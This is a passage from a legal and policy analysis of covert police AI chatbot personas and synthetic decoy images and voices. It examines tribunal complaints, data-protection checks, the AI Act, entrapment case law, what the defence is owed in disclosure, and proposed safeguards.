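| EU data protection authority that checks police files on her behalf | Anyone whom the police refuse access to their own data | Deletion, correction or a ban on using the data | At least that the authority made the necessary checks |
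| Access to intelligence files under the Inter-American Court's *CAJAR* judgment | Anyone whose data the agencies hold | Correction or deletion | The data, unless there is a specific reason for secrecy |
| Article 85 of the AI Act | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act | Measures against the AI system or its provider | Possibly nothing |

### The British tribunal

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal comes closest to solving the problem of proof. Complaining is free, and complainants often need only describe what happened as best they can before the tribunal investigates. Singh (2025), in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal*, a lecture he gave after seven years as its president, explains that authorities must hand over the documents the tribunal requires. The tribunal can also have the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors visit without warning. When one police force said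 it held no relevant information, inspectors checked by going to its offices, interviewing staff and searching the records.

*Investigatory Powers Tribunal Claims and Complaints* (Berry, 2023), a paper for police lawyers, explains that the tribunal's remit covers surveillance that the police should have considered getting approved but did not. A force could not avoid the tribunal merely by failing to apply for an authorisation for Leon. It could not avoid it by using a contractor either, because the tribunal's *What we do* says it accepts complaints about companies if the complainant believes they are acting for an authority.

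A force might instead argue that nobody could have authorised Leon under the statute on covert powers, because it defines a covert source as a person. The tribunal has turned cases away on similar grounds. In 2006 it refused to hear the case of a retired officer whose former force had paid private agents to film him outside his house, because the statute did not cover surveillance for an ordinary employment matter. The argument is weaker for Leon, because that operation was about crime and its stored messages look like directed surveillance. If the argument succeeded, Ines would have to go to the ordinary courts, which would not investigate for her.

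According to Berry, the tribunal upheld no complaints in 2021. It dismissed 43 per cent as frivolous and 27 per cent as vexatious, and made "no determination" in the complainant's favour in 13 per cent. A 2022 tribunal report, quoted by the campaign group Police Spies Out of Lives, put the share upheld below 4 per cent in every year from 2017 to 2021. The report described the other 96 per cent as complaints in which the tribunal had found no activity or only lawful activity. This overstates what the tribunal knew, since it has no duty to consider frivolous complaints.

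Many people who fear surveillance are wrong, so a low success rate doesn't prove that the tribunal fails people. How successful complainants got their evidence is more revealing. Kate Wilson won after her former partner's real identity came out. Gary Davies, a retired police officer, won after his criminal trial revealed that nobody had authorised the officer who watched him on a train. The tribunal upheld no complaint about the intelligence agencies' surveillance until Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013, according to The Register (2016).

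The same thing happened in July 2026 in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *BBC & Kearney and Moore v PSNI and Others*. The journalist Vincent Kearney had learned from documents disclosed in another person's case that the authorities had obtained his phone records. The police in Northern Ireland and MI5 each had to pay him £10,000. In the same judgment, the tribunal dealt with Christopher Moore's claim, for which it had no evidence it could discuss in public. It considered his case in secret and made no determination in his favour.

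A person without proof can get the tribunal to investigate, but most of the cases it is known to have upheld began with proof from elsewhere. Because the investigations are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether those that found nothing did so because there was nothing to find.

### Making a tribunal work for chatbots

The tribunal usually directs the police to search their records for a named person and their contact details. This would fail in an investigation into Leon because the records of Leon's chats contain only user names, a problem that seldom arises with telephone taps. A search for Ines's real name would find nothing, and the force could honestly report that it held nothing on her. The complaint form therefore has to ask for her user name and Leon's. But if the tribunal gave the police both of her names, they would learn that she was behind an account on a server where people sold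 pills. The inspectors should do the search themselves and not tell the force who asked.

"No determination" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that nothing happened or that something happened that was lawful, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Possible complaint outcomes*. Computer Weekly's *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal explained* reports that the tribunal inherited this formula from its predecessor, which never upheld a complaint. The ambiguity was meant to stop criminals and foreign agents from using complaints to find out whether anyone was watching them.

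That is a good reason for a vague reply while Leon is active, since every dealer on the server could otherwise ask the tribunal about each new customer. The reason becomes weak once the operation is over. The tribunal could send everyone the same neutral reply at first, keep the complaint on file and check the account name against a list of finished police operations every few months. Ines would get a proper answer when secrecy was no longer needed, and a dealer would learn nothing useful in the meantime.

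People normally have one year after the conduct to complain about it, although the tribunal can extend this if it is fair to do so. For covert chatbots, the year should start when the person learns what happened, because a twelve-year-old who talked to Maya may be an adult before she finds out.

In Kearney's case the tribunal also explained that the claimant must prove an authority interfered with their rights, and the authority must then justify the interference. This helped Kearney a good deal, because London's Metropolitan Police no longer had the authorisation for one set of his phone records, and MI5 asked too late for time to find evidence about events nearly twenty years earlier. Both had to accept findings that they had acted unlawfully and disproportionately.

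Missing records would help Ines less. She would win if the police had kept the messages but lost the authorisation. But if they had deleted everything, she could not prove that Leon was theirs, and they would never have to justify using him. A law on covert chatbots should therefore require the tribunal to assume that a plausible complaint is true when the police have not kept the records they were obliged to keep.

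### Checks by data protection authorities

If police in the EU refuse to tell someone what data they hold about her, the 2016 directive on police data lets her ask the data protection authority to check on her behalf. The authority can look at the file even though she cannot, but it may tell her only that it has made all the necessary checks.

The EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a man in Belgium in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-333/22), decided in November 2023. The authorities had refused him security clearance for a job at an event in Brussels because he had taken part in ten demonstrations. He asked the body that supervises police data to check his file, and it told him little more than that it had done so. Belgian law gave him no way to challenge this reply in court.

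EU judges held that the person must be able to challenge the authority's reply in court, because the reply is a binding decision that ends the check. That court must be able to examine the authority's reasons and the evidence, even if the person cannot see all of it. National law must also let the authority tell the person more than the minimum when secrecy does not prevent it.

This gives Ines a second opinion from a judge. An authority that knows nobody will review its work has little reason to search hard. She might still learn nothing herself. The check also concerns what the police do with her data, so it could get her messages deleted without anyone asking whether Leon should have befriended her.

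### The Inter-American Court and access to files

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which applies the American Convention on Human Rights in much of Latin America, has recognised a right to informational self-determination. People can find out what data public bodies hold about them, including in intelligence files, and have it corrected or deleted. The court recognised this right in *Members of the José Alvear Restrepo Lawyers' Collective v. Colombia* (2023), known as *CAJAR*, a case about human rights lawyers whom Colombian intelligence agencies had monitored for years.

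Colombia may still refuse access, for example to protect national security, but it has to give reasons that an independent authority can review. The court ordered Colombia to let the victims see their files and to change its law so that others could use the right. Under this approach, Ines could ask what the state had on her without suspecting any particular operation, and the authorities would have to justify withholding it.

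The judgment does not bind European states, and a formal right of access can be of little use if the agencies decide what counts as her file. Still, it starts from the person's right to see the data, whereas the Strasbourg court starts from the state's need for secrecy and asks what can compensate for it.

### What the AI Act adds

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, a person or organisation can complain to a market surveillance authority without being a victim. For example, a digital rights group that had obtained a copy of a contract for police AI personas could complain without showing that any persona had contacted its members. The European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, does not accept complaints made purely in the public interest.

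The right to complain is much less useful to Ines, because an exempt use of Leon does not breach the Act. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not entitle her to a decision or compensation. The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not help her either, because it covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, not conversations.

A complaint could still prompt an authority to check whether the police meet the exemption's conditions, but this is far more likely if it comes from an organisation with documents than from a person who can only report that a friend disappeared.

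### What a remedy should be able to order

If Ines wins, the most obvious remedy is to let her take a copy of her conversations and then delete them. The order must cover every other copy. In Kearney's case, the Metropolitan Police had passed some of his phone data to officers from another force in 2018, years after collecting it, and the tribunal treated the later storage and use as a separate breach. Leon's supplier may also have the messages. If anyone used them to train a newer persona, deleting them will not remove what the model learned, so the tribunal should be able to order the force to stop using that model.

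A program's guess about someone is harder to correct than a factual error. Rotaru could show that he was not the man in the file, but Ines can't prove that she isn't a "likely buyer". If the label was based on data from an unlawful conversation, the tribunal should be able to order the police to withdraw it and inform everyone who received it.

Few of the British tribunal's compensation awards exceed £10,000, according to Berry. In December 2024 it awarded £4,000 each to two documentary makers whom the police had put under surveillance to find a source, The Independent reported. Kearney's lawyers pointed to phone-hacking cases in which newspapers had paid between £72,500 and £260,250, but the tribunal followed the lower awards from Strasbourg. The tribunal has also decided that it cannot make the losing side pay the winner's legal costs, Singh reports, so a lawyer could easily cost Ines more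 than she would win.

But small awards add up when software has talked to many people. Leon had long conversations with 55 people who were not suspects. If each received £4,000, the police would owe £220,000. That would give a force a reason to limit how many people its personas talk to, but only if those people find out and complain.

The tribunal must also be able to end the whole operation, since one order covers all 2,000 people who talked to Leon. The British tribunal can cancel authorisations, as it did in the documentary makers' case. If the persona's instructions are at fault, the order should extend to every other persona that uses them.

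Stopping Leon while the tribunal is still investigating is more delicate. If Leon stops replying the day after Ines complains, she will know she was right, and a suspect could find out the same way by complaining. The tribunal could instead have an officer take over the account and end the conversations gradually, without asking new questions of anyone who is not a suspect.

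## What must a defendant be told about evidence gathered by an AI?

Most people who find out about a covert police operation do so because a prosecutor has charged them. Ines needed a tribunal to look into her suspicions about Leon, but the five suspects from the same chat server will each get a lawyer, a case file and a judge who has to hear them. The criminal trial is therefore the remedy people will use most, though it helps only those the state prosecutes.

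As the European Commission reads it, the AI Act's law-enforcement exemption leaves the rules on evidence unchanged, so the police can't use it to hide Leon from the court, and a prosecutor can't cite it to withhold Leon's instructions. On the Commission's reading, the exemption also doesn't affect the EU's 2012 directive on the right to information in criminal proceedings, which requires the authorities to give the defence access to all material evidence they hold, for or against the accused, in time to prepare. The authorities may refuse only for reasons such as a serious threat to someone's life, and a court must be able to review the refusal.

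The directive does not specify what counts as material evidence when software wrote one side of a conversation. What is material depends on what the defence could argue, and its strongest argument will usually be that the police caused the crime.

### When the police cause the crime

The European Court of Human Rights first ruled on entrapment in *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998). Police officers had reached Teixeira de Castro through two intermediaries and asked him for drugs. He had no criminal record, the police knew nothing about him, and he had to get the drugs from someone else. The Court found his trial unfair from the outset.

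*Ramanauskas v. Lithuania* (2008) concerned a prosecutor who took a bribe from an undercover anti-corruption officer. The officer had initiated all their meetings, and the police had only rumours that the prosecutor was corrupt. The Court defined police incitement as going beyond "essentially passive" investigation and influencing a person so strongly that he commits an offence he would otherwise not have committed.

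The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bannikova v. Russia* (2010) gives the fullest account of how judges apply this definition. They first ask whether the police had good reason to suspect this person, based on verifiable information. An old conviction is not enough, but someone who knows current drug prices and can deliver at short notice looks more like a dealer. Judges also ask whether the police joined a crime already under way or started one.

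The judges then look for signs of pressure, which include contacting the person first, asking again after a refusal, offering more than the usual price and appealing to compassion, for example by mentioning withdrawal symptoms.

The prosecution must prove that there was no incitement, unless the defendant's claim is wholly improbable. This is difficult if nobody independent approved or supervised the operation. In an earlier Russian case, the body that carried out an undercover drug purchase had also approved it, giving hardly any reasons. The European Court of Human Rights (2021) later traced entrapment in a group of Russian cases to structural problems in the rules on such purchases, and required Russia to reform those rules.

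The Court also examines how the national judges dealt with the claim. Even if the defendant pleads guilty, the judges must find out why the police mounted the operation, how far the police took part in the offence and what pressure they applied. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Anzina and Others v. Russia*, the national courts focused on how the defendants behaved during the purchase and did not assess how the police and their informers treated them. The Court held that this was not a proper review.

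Natalya Bannikova sold more than four kilograms of cannabis to an undercover agent, but said that a man called Vladimir had pestered and threatened her for months beforehand. The Court ruled against her. It saw no sign that Vladimir worked for the security service, and recorded calls with her supplier mentioned earlier sales. She also asked for recordings of her calls with the agents, and the Court accepted that none existed. A police force could not easily say the same of Leon's conversations, because software needs a copy of a conversation to continue it.

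### One message from Leon

Tomas, a kitchen porter, joins Leon's server to complain about night shifts and has never offered anything for sale. In his second week of talking to Leon, he mentions that his doctor prescribed him sleeping tablets after an accident. Leon writes that he hasn't slept for three days and asks Tomas to sell him a few. Tomas apologises and says he needs them himself.

If Leon replies "fair enough, hope your back gets better", there is no offence, although a defence lawyer could already ask why Leon approached Tomas at all. Suppose Leon instead replies "please, I can't do another night like this, I'll give you 60 for a strip", when other people on the server charge 15. The next day Tomas sells him ten tablets.

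That reply contains three of the warning signs. Leon asks again after a refusal, offers four times the usual price and appeals to pity, much as a buyer might by mentioning withdrawal symptoms. Since Leon had also raised the idea of a sale, and the police had no reason to suspect Tomas, a court should find incitement. A judge who read only the last few messages, about the price and the handover, might take Tomas for a dealer who charges high prices.

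The case would be different if Tomas had posted a price list before Leon wrote to him. Leon could then ask what was left and buy it at the advertised price, because he would be joining an existing business. In the football chat, the suspect who grooms Maya on his own initiative would also have little ground for complaint. The boy who boasted about pills would have a stronger defence if Maya had asked him to prove his boast and he had gone to a cousin for pills, because his case would resemble Teixeira de Castro's.

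The police might reply that nobody told Leon to beg. The Court's definition covers officers and "persons acting on their instructions", and software is neither. But the force chose the software, gave it a goal and used what it collected, so a court would probably treat Leon's messages as the force's own. It should not matter whether an officer or a language model wrote them, because Tomas felt the same pressure either way.

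It might matter who ran the software. In a British case, a journalist set up an actor and gave the recordings to the police afterwards. The Court did not treat this as police entrapment, because the journalist was not working for the state. The same reasoning could apply to a charity that ran a decoy on its own initiative, but not to a company that runs Leon under a police contract.

### Adapting to a person's weakness

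Human agents also exploit people's vulnerabilities. *Grooming Extremism*, an article on the FBI's treatment of young people with disabilities, cites a 2023 report in The Intercept that online undercover agents had "groomed" two teenagers with mental illnesses and disabilities during operations that lasted years. One mother had begged for mental health care for her son, and the agents intervened as soon as he turned eighteen.

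A language model can find a person's weakness without anyone deciding to look for one, because it adjusts its replies to what the person writes. If Tomas responds to sympathy, he will probably get more of it. Leon's life story adds to the problem, because a student who can't sleep is a plausible buyer of sleeping pills but also appeals to people's compassion before he has asked for anything. A harmless-looking instruction such as "stay friendly and keep the conversation going" could have the same effect.

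Leon also makes it possible to study whether the same approach would have drawn in people with no inclination to offend, which courts normally have to guess. Suppose the logs show that he sent similar pleas to twenty people who had never offered anything for sale, and three sold him tablets. The defence would argue that an approach creates crime if it turns three in twenty ordinary users into dealers. The prosecution would answer that seventeen people refused, so Tomas could have refused too. The defence has the better argument, because the legal question is whether Tomas would have sold tablets without Leon, and a person can give in to pressure that most others resist.

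### People the chatbot never spoke to

Police can also incite someone indirectly. In *Akbay and Others v. Germany* (2020), police suspected N.A. of dealing in heroin. Months of contact with an informant did not confirm the suspicion, but the informant kept encouraging him for about a year and a half to import drugs. The police offered an apparently safe route through the port of Bremerhaven, and the informant would earn a bonus if N.A. committed a serious offence.

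N.A. eventually imported cocaine and involved two other men, neither of whom had met the informant or the undercover agent. The European Court of Human Rights found that the police had also incited the first man, a friend who joined because N.A. had told him about the safe route. It found that they had not incited the second, who only agreed to drive the drugs from a flat in Bremerhaven to Berlin, because the police had no part in that journey.

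The Court considers whether the police could foresee that their target would involve others, whether police conduct determined what those people did, and whether the national courts treated them as accomplices. Suppose Leon had asked Tomas, who has only ten tablets, for a hundred. The police could then foresee that Tomas would ask someone else for the rest. A flatmate who supplied them after reading Leon's pleas would have a good claim of incitement, but a courier who delivered the parcel for a fee and had never heard of Leon would not. The flatmate would need Leon's messages to Tomas to prove his claim, even though he had no contact with Leon himself.

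German courts had accepted that the police incited N.A. and his friend, and had roughly halved their sentences. The Court held that this was not enough, and that the trial court should have excluded all evidence resulting from the incitement or applied a procedure with similar consequences, such as ending the prosecution. The exclusion had to cover the men's confessions too, because the informant had given his handlers a partly untrue account and the men could reveal what he had done only by admitting the offence.

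A complete log would spare Tomas that dilemma. His lawyer could point to Leon's plea without Tomas having to testify that he sold anything.

### What the defence needs

Tomas's lawyer must first be told that Leon was software. No judgment of the European Court of Human Rights appears to say this explicitly, but it follows from the court's case law, which requires all relevant information on incitement to come before the trial court, even if the prosecution did not put it in its file. A lawyer who believes that an officer wrote the messages will not ask for the model's instructions. The duty also applies when the police used Leon only for a lead and then arrested Tomas in an apparently routine search.

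| Material | What it could reveal about Tomas's case |
|---|---|
| Every message between Leon and Tomas, with times | Who first suggested a sale, and what happened after the refusal |
| Leon's instructions and all changes to them | Whether anyone told him to plead or to raise the price |
| Drafts that a filter blocked or an officer rewrote | Whether the police knew that he tended to push people |
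| The model's version and settings | Whether an expert can test the same software |
| What Leon knew before his first message | Whether the police suspected Tomas or picked someone tired and short of money |
| Leon's other conversations | Whether he made the same plea to others, and how many gave in |
| The judge's order and the police request | What reasons the police gave, and which limits Leon broke |

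The trial court has to decide why the police mounted the operation and how far they took part in the offence, and it can't do so from the messages alone. A prosecutor could object that only the messages matter, since Tomas never saw the instructions or the drafts. That is a good argument about pressure, which depends on what Tomas read, but not about the other two questions.

The defence also needs a way to check the log. Tomas's phone may hold his own copy, but many apps delete messages automatically. The records a supervisor needs would also let the defence check the log, if the police kept them in a form that reveals later changes.

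An expert for the defence could then test the software by playing Tomas several hundred times and refusing to sell each time. If Leon asked again in three out of 300 runs, the message to Tomas was probably a rare fault. If he asked again in 200, the instructions or the model routinely led him to apply pressure. The test needs the same version of the software, so a police contract should require the supplier to keep it available until the last appeal is over.

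The Court normally expects undercover agents to appear at trial so that the defence can question them, or at least expects detailed reasons if they do not. Leon can't appear, and asking the model why it wrote the message would be useless because it would produce a new, plausible text instead of recalling a decision. The court should hear the people who can explain the message, such as the officer who ran the operation, whoever wrote the instructions and an engineer from the supplier.

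### What the police may keep back

The European Court of Human Rights allows states to withhold evidence from the defence when this is strictly necessary to protect national security, secret police methods or another person's fundamental rights. The national court must then compensate for the difficulties this causes the defence.

The European Court of Human Rights has limited how courts may withhold evidence from the defence. In *Edwards and Lewis v. the United Kingdom* (2004), the trial judges had looked at secret material without the defence and had also ruled on the entrapment claims. The Court held that because entrapment was so closely connected to the charges, the defence could not be excluded from material the prosecution had seen. A special advocate, a lawyer who sees secret material on the defendant's behalf, might not make up for this exclusion if the material is important to the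 outcome.

For Leon, three kinds of secrecy call for different treatment. Messages from other users contain private matters, such as what Ines wrote about her mother. The defence can get these conversations with names removed, and for most of them an agreed expert could count how often Leon pleaded and record what happened next. Leon's instructions are a police method, but they need little protection once the trial begins because the persona is no longer useful. If the police use the same text in other operations, the defence lawyer could read it under a duty of confidentiality.

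The supplier's trade secrets are the weakest reason for secrecy, although Pinal County's chief deputy relied on them when an elected official asked about Overwatch. They are not among the Court's examples of public interests that justify withholding evidence. If a company refuses to show a court how its product behaves, the prosecution should not use the evidence the product gathered.

Prosecutors should also disclose the order that authorised Leon. According to the Registry of the European Court of Human Rights, refusing without a valid reason to disclose a surveillance authorisation prevents an independent tribunal from reviewing whether the measure was lawful and necessary.

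### Evidence from an unlawful operation

Entrapment and a breach of privacy have very different consequences at trial. If the police ran Maya without a proper legal basis, they would probably have breached Article 8, but the court could still use the messages to convict the man who groomed her.

In *Bykov v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights found that the use of a hidden transmitter had violated Article 8 but that the trial was still fair, because Bykov had been able to challenge the recording and it was not the only evidence. Six of the seventeen judges disagreed that the trial was fair.

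The Registry cites *Macharik v. the Czech Republic* (2025) for the current approach to judging the trial as a whole. The judges consider whether the defendant could challenge the evidence and whether the way the police obtained it casts doubt on its accuracy. They may also weigh the public interest in punishing the offence against the individual's interest in a lawful investigation. If the evidence came from a breach of Article 8, they consider whether the national court relied on other evidence.

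A challenge by the man in the football chat would therefore probably fail if the police also found the messages on his phone. It would be much stronger if an incomplete transcript from Maya were the only evidence.

This approach gives the police a weak incentive to get approval, since a conviction can stand without it. But under automatic exclusion, an error in an order meant mainly to protect others would free a man who had groomed children. A reasonable compromise would be to exclude messages if the police deliberately avoided a judge, or if the defence can't test the messages because records are missing.

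In *Prokuratuur*, the EU's Court of Justice held that criminal courts must disregard phone data obtained in breach of EU law if the defendant can't comment on it effectively, it comes from a field the judges don't know, and it is likely to weigh heavily in the findings of fact. Chatbot logs disclosed without the chatbot's instructions or model version could easily meet all three conditions, although the judgment does not cover such logs directly.

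### Challenges so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a challenge to an undercover conversation that an AI system conducted by itself. The nearest case is from Montana. Citizen Portal's *Justices question police tactics and 'outrageous government conduct' in online sting* (2026), a machine-written summary of a state Supreme Court hearing, describes a sting in which an assistant police chief put an AI-altered, younger-looking photograph on a dating app. The defence argued that the police had engineered the crime. The state replied that the defendant had sent most of the messages and the officers had not induced him. The judges reserved their decision. The summary gives no indication that software wrote the messages.

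Other recent American cases concern human officers. In *State v. Buranek* (Orme, 2025), a Utah appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had spent one night messaging an agent posing as a 13-year-old girl. The court rejected his argument that the state had failed to disprove entrapment.

Under American law, the entrapment defence has two elements, according to *Induced or Predisposed*, an article by the police training company Lexipol: the government induced the crime, and the defendant was not already disposed to commit it. The second element can make the defence risky to use. In the California case summarised in Midpage's *People v. Harzan* (2026), the trial judge ruled that prosecutors could use allegations from the defendant's teenage years if he argued entrapment. The defendant dropped the defence and was convicted, but an appeal court reversed the conviction in April 2026.

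The lack of cases about AI-run conversations may reflect how few arrests the products have led to, but some defendants may also never have learned that the lead against them came from an AI persona.

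## What safeguards do undisclosed synthetic images, voices and video need?

A defendant can ask the court for Maya's messages and instructions, but Maya's portrait may harm people who have no part in the case. The man in the football chat may have saved the picture and shared it. If it happens to look like a real girl in another town, strangers may mistake her for Maya long after the trial.

### Whose faces the police have used

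In Livonia, Michigan, police used an AI-generated photograph to pose as a boy on the dating app Taimi. According to Cole, McKailey Scott, an officer on an FBI task force, opened the account under the name "Caleb" and gave no age. A man wrote to the account and kept writing after Scott told him that Caleb was 15. The police identified him partly by running pictures of his face through Clearview AI, a facial recognition service. They arrested him when he drove to meet "Caleb", and he confessed.

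*Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* describes Connecticut officers who alter their own faces instead. A Bloomfield officer sent a suspect a younger version of herself. Hartford police put three "age-reduced" pictures of a detective in an advertisement on a website that they suspected of promoting prostitution, including by minors. Three men replied and went to a hotel, even though she had clearly presented herself as 15. Hartford has used the technique for about two years, and a California officer had used it by January 2022 to pass for a 13-year-old boy.

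In a third group of cases, it is unclear whose face was used to make the picture. ClickOnDetroit's *Wayne County man indicted for trying to rent 8-year-old girl for $250* (2026) quotes a federal complaint that calls an undercover agent's images "age regressed" and "gender swapped". Both terms suggest that someone altered photographs of a real person.

| Case | Who decided | Whose likeness | What official papers disclose |
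|---|---|---|---|
| Livonia | Police, apparently without outside approval | Nobody's, as far as is known | The affidavit calls the photograph AI-generated |
| Bloomfield | Police | The officer's own | Unclear, though police described the method to the press |
| Hartford | Police | A detective's | A police report describes the advertisement |
| Wayne County | Unclear | Unclear | The complaint calls the images "age regressed" and "gender swapped" |

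A sergeant in a group of nine Hartford-area departments says that they use the technology "judiciously", but the departments decide what that means. Connecticut has been more cautious about police reports drafted by AI. In April 2026 the Connecticut Division of Criminal Justice (2026) publicised a moratorium on them. Mahony reports that the state's chief prosecutor wanted agencies to test the software and set policies first. As described, the pause does not cover decoy pictures.

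No European police force appears to have acknowledged sending suspects AI-generated faces. German officers pose as children in chats and online games, according to Voogt in *LKA fahndet im Netz nach Sexualstraftätern*, but that is the older technique of an officer using a false name. If a European force copied the Connecticut method, it would need the exemptions in Article 50 even though the face belongs to its own officer. The European Commission counts substantial changes to a face as manipulation that providers must mark, and mentions de-aging as a change that can make content falsely appear authentic.

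### Why the police prefer synthetic pictures

The best police argument for synthetic images is that they replace photographs of real children, which Aaron Boisvert, a Hartford police lieutenant, considers unethical to use. Giving a sex offender a real child's photograph is a harm in itself, and no child can properly consent to it.

Photographs of real adults also cause problems that generated faces would avoid. In *Notification of Concerns regarding Use of Photographs of FBI Employees*, Horowitz (2021), the US Justice Department's inspector general, reported that an FBI agent had used pictures of female support staff to pose as under-age girls in a sex trafficking investigation, although the women were not certified for undercover work. Staff who provided photographs were told not to tell anyone, even their supervisors, according to Kennedy's *FBI used 'provocative' photos of female staffers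 as bait*. FEDweek's *IG faults FBI for using employee photos to bait sexual predators* reports that the FBI did not know whether the pictures were still online.

Synthetic pictures also let an officer respond when a suspect demands a new photograph as proof. If the officer can't send one, the suspect may move on to a real child.

These arguments support using invented faces and officers' own faces, but not imitating anyone else or keeping the pictures secret once the case is over. Even an image of an invented child still depends partly on real children, because image generators learn what children look like from photographs.

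### What a picture does that a conversation does not

Maya's conversation stops when the police switch off the software, but anyone who has received the portrait can copy it, crop it and repost it without the name or date. Anyone who visited the website could see the Hartford advertisement. A charity worker who looks for trafficked girls might have saved the pictures and reported a child in danger, and another police force might then have spent weeks searching for her.

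Platforms can spread a decoy further than the police intended. In 2024 New Mexico sued the company behind Snapchat after investigators set up an account with AI-generated images of a child. The platform allegedly recommended the account to dangerous accounts. That was useful evidence against the company, but it also means the investigators did not control who saw the pictures.

A synthetic face can resemble a real person's. The police may not know that person exists, and she has no way of finding out that the image came from the police.

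A fake picture can weaken trust in genuine ones. Felipe Rodriguez, a former New York detective, expects defence lawyers to tell the court that the picture "isn't even real" as part of an entrapment argument. It would be more serious if people began to doubt police appeals for missing children. A faked public appeal would add a great deal to that risk, while one portrait in a private chat adds very little.

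### The woman whose photographs the police borrowed

After Sondra Arquiett was arrested in a cocaine case in New York, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) took photographs from her seized phone. An agent used them to create a Facebook profile in her name and tried to befriend people she knew, according to Techdirt's *DOJ Pays $134,000 To Settle Case Of DEA Agents Impersonating A Woman* (2015). She did not know about the profile until a friend mentioned it.

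BuzzFeed News' *Justice Department Settles Lawsuit Over Fake Facebook Page* reports that the agent also used the profile to contact a wanted fugitive, which Arquiett said had endangered her. A dealer who realised that the police were behind the page could have taken her for an informer. One photograph showed two young children who had nothing to do with the investigation. BuzzFeed News describes them as hers, while SC Media describes them as her son and niece.

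Arquiett sued in 2013, partly for emotional distress, according to Courthouse News. The Justice Department defended the practice at first, then promised to review it. *US settles case over fake Facebook page* (Tucker, 2015) reports that the department agreed in January 2015 to pay her $134,000 without admitting wrongdoing. An official said the settlement showed that the government was mindful of "the rights of third parties", according to Neavling's *Justice Department to Pay $134,000 to Woman After DEA Set Up Bogus*.

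The AI Act uses nearly the same phrase for chatbots but not for deep fakes, although Arquiett is a good example of the third party it ought to protect. Her case is a weak precedent because it was settled, which left the law undecided.

An agent today wouldn't need Arquiett's phone, because software could use one picture from a public profile to produce new photographs of her in places she had never visited. Her friends could not recognise these as old pictures. The European Commission notes that data protection law and the rules on people's images and voices still apply to deep fakes of real people. A European police force would therefore need a separate legal basis for using her face, even if the law excused it from labelling the images.

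### Using the likeness of a real child

The police sometimes have a reason to imitate a particular child. In October 2018 a 15-year-old girl told her mother that a man from a chat group for teenagers was sending her sexually explicit pictures. The mother went to the police, and an officer took over the girl's account and kept writing to the man, according to the Justice Department. If the man had asked for a new photograph, the officer would have had a difficult choice. Today software could make one from the girl's old pictures.

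If the police used the girl's face, they would give a suspected abuser a new picture of his victim, which he could keep, alter and trade. She would have to live with that as an adult. A prosecutor could argue that the man already knows her face, that any other face would end the operation, and that her mother might agree, but the harm to the girl would remain. The European Court of Human Rights takes control over a child's image seriously. In *Reklos and Davourlis v. Greece* (2009), it found a violation of Article 8 because the Greek courts had not protected a newborn photographed without the parents' consent.

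Parental consent should not be enough for a synthetic picture of a real child. The officer can write in the girl's name, if she and her mother agree, and make an excuse any teenager might make for not sending a photograph. Police will sometimes lose a suspect this way, but in a case like this one they already have the messages he sent to the girl herself.

### Illegal images as an entrance fee

Some groups that trade in child abuse images admit only people who upload such images, partly to keep the police out. Section 184b of Germany's Criminal Code makes it a crime to distribute this material, including realistic images of invented children. Since 2020 it has made an exception for officers in a criminal investigation. They may use only images that do not show a real event and were not made using a photograph of a child or teenager, and only when the investigation would otherwise be hopeless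 or much harder.

Section 110d of the Code of Criminal Procedure also requires a court's written, time-limited consent. The application must explain how the force has prepared the officers for the work. In an emergency, a prosecutor's consent is enough at first, but the operation must stop if the court does not agree within three working days.

This is the best existing model for covert synthetic media, because an independent body has to approve the use of the image itself and the law limits how the police may make it. A judge who approves such an image accepts the harm of adding to the supply of abuse images in order to reach people who abuse children. Members of the group may pass the images to other groups, and investigators abroad may then look for a victim who does not exist.

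The wording also leaves a gap for AI. It excludes images made using a photograph of a child, but does not mention the photographs used to train the generator. The exclusion might apply only to photographs that an officer feeds into the software to make a particular image. If it also covers the training photographs, hardly any realistic generator would qualify. The court should at least ask what the generator was trained on, and refuse if the training material included real abuse.

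### Borrowing a voice

Suppose the police suspect a man of hiding stolen money, so they clone his brother's voice, ring him and ask where it is. This exploits trust more directly than an invented persona does, because the man believes he is talking to his brother rather than a stranger. If he has already refused to answer police questions, the call also comes close to the police's use of an informer in Richard Allan's cell, though this man, unlike Allan, is at home and can hang up.

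The brother may fare worse. The suspect could blame him for the arrest and take revenge, and a recording in which he seems to know about the money could later make him look like an accomplice. The police also need samples of his speech. If these came from a telephone tap, the judge approved only listening to the brother, not imitating him. The DEA put material to a similar new use when it made a profile from the contents of Arquiett's phone.

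A workable rule would require the brother's written consent. A willing brother could make the call himself, but cloning would still be useful where taking part in person is dangerous. With a cloned voice, the man who wore the transmitter in *Bykov* could have helped the police from a safe place.

### Events that never happened

The European Commission's example of a video of invented events does not specify who would see it, and the audience matters a great deal. The police could show a fabricated photograph of a murder scene to one suspect, to make him believe that a hired killer had committed the murder, or they could release it to the press.

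The Russian police did something close to the second when they announced a false death in *Bykov*. The Strasbourg judgment deals with the recording that followed, not with the people who read the false news. Relatives may grieve for someone who is alive, witnesses may come forward about a crime that did not happen, and newspapers may print a falsehood in good faith. None of them is under surveillance, so the usual rules do not protect them.

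Covert synthetic media aimed at the public should be banned outright, including false news, false official warnings and invented public events. A police force could object that publicity is sometimes the only way to convince a suspect, and that faking a death can protect the intended victim. But the force can still give the suspect the false story privately, or announce nothing and keep the victim hidden. If neither works, it should give up the operation, because people have to be able to rely on its later announcements.

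The Hartford advertisement is a borderline case because anybody could see it. But it ran on a single website that the police already suspected, and it was not presented as public information. A judge could approve such an advertisement for a named site and a fixed number of days.

### What the surveillance rules lack

The rules on secret surveillance protect the person the state watches. Rules on synthetic media also need to protect the person depicted and the people who see or hear the material, and two of the usual safeguards have to work almost in reverse.

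| Rule for telephone taps | Version for synthetic media |
|---|---|
| A judge approves the tap beforehand | The judge also sees the portrait or voice sample and learns whose likeness it uses |
| The order identifies a person or a line | The order lists the accounts and sites where the item may appear |
| The tap ends on a fixed date | The police take down every copy they control by that date |
| The police destroy irrelevant recordings | The police keep a sealed copy of every item |
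| The police tell the target afterwards | The police ask the person depicted beforehand |
| People who suspect a tap can complain | Anyone who finds or resembles a decoy can ask the supervisor about it |

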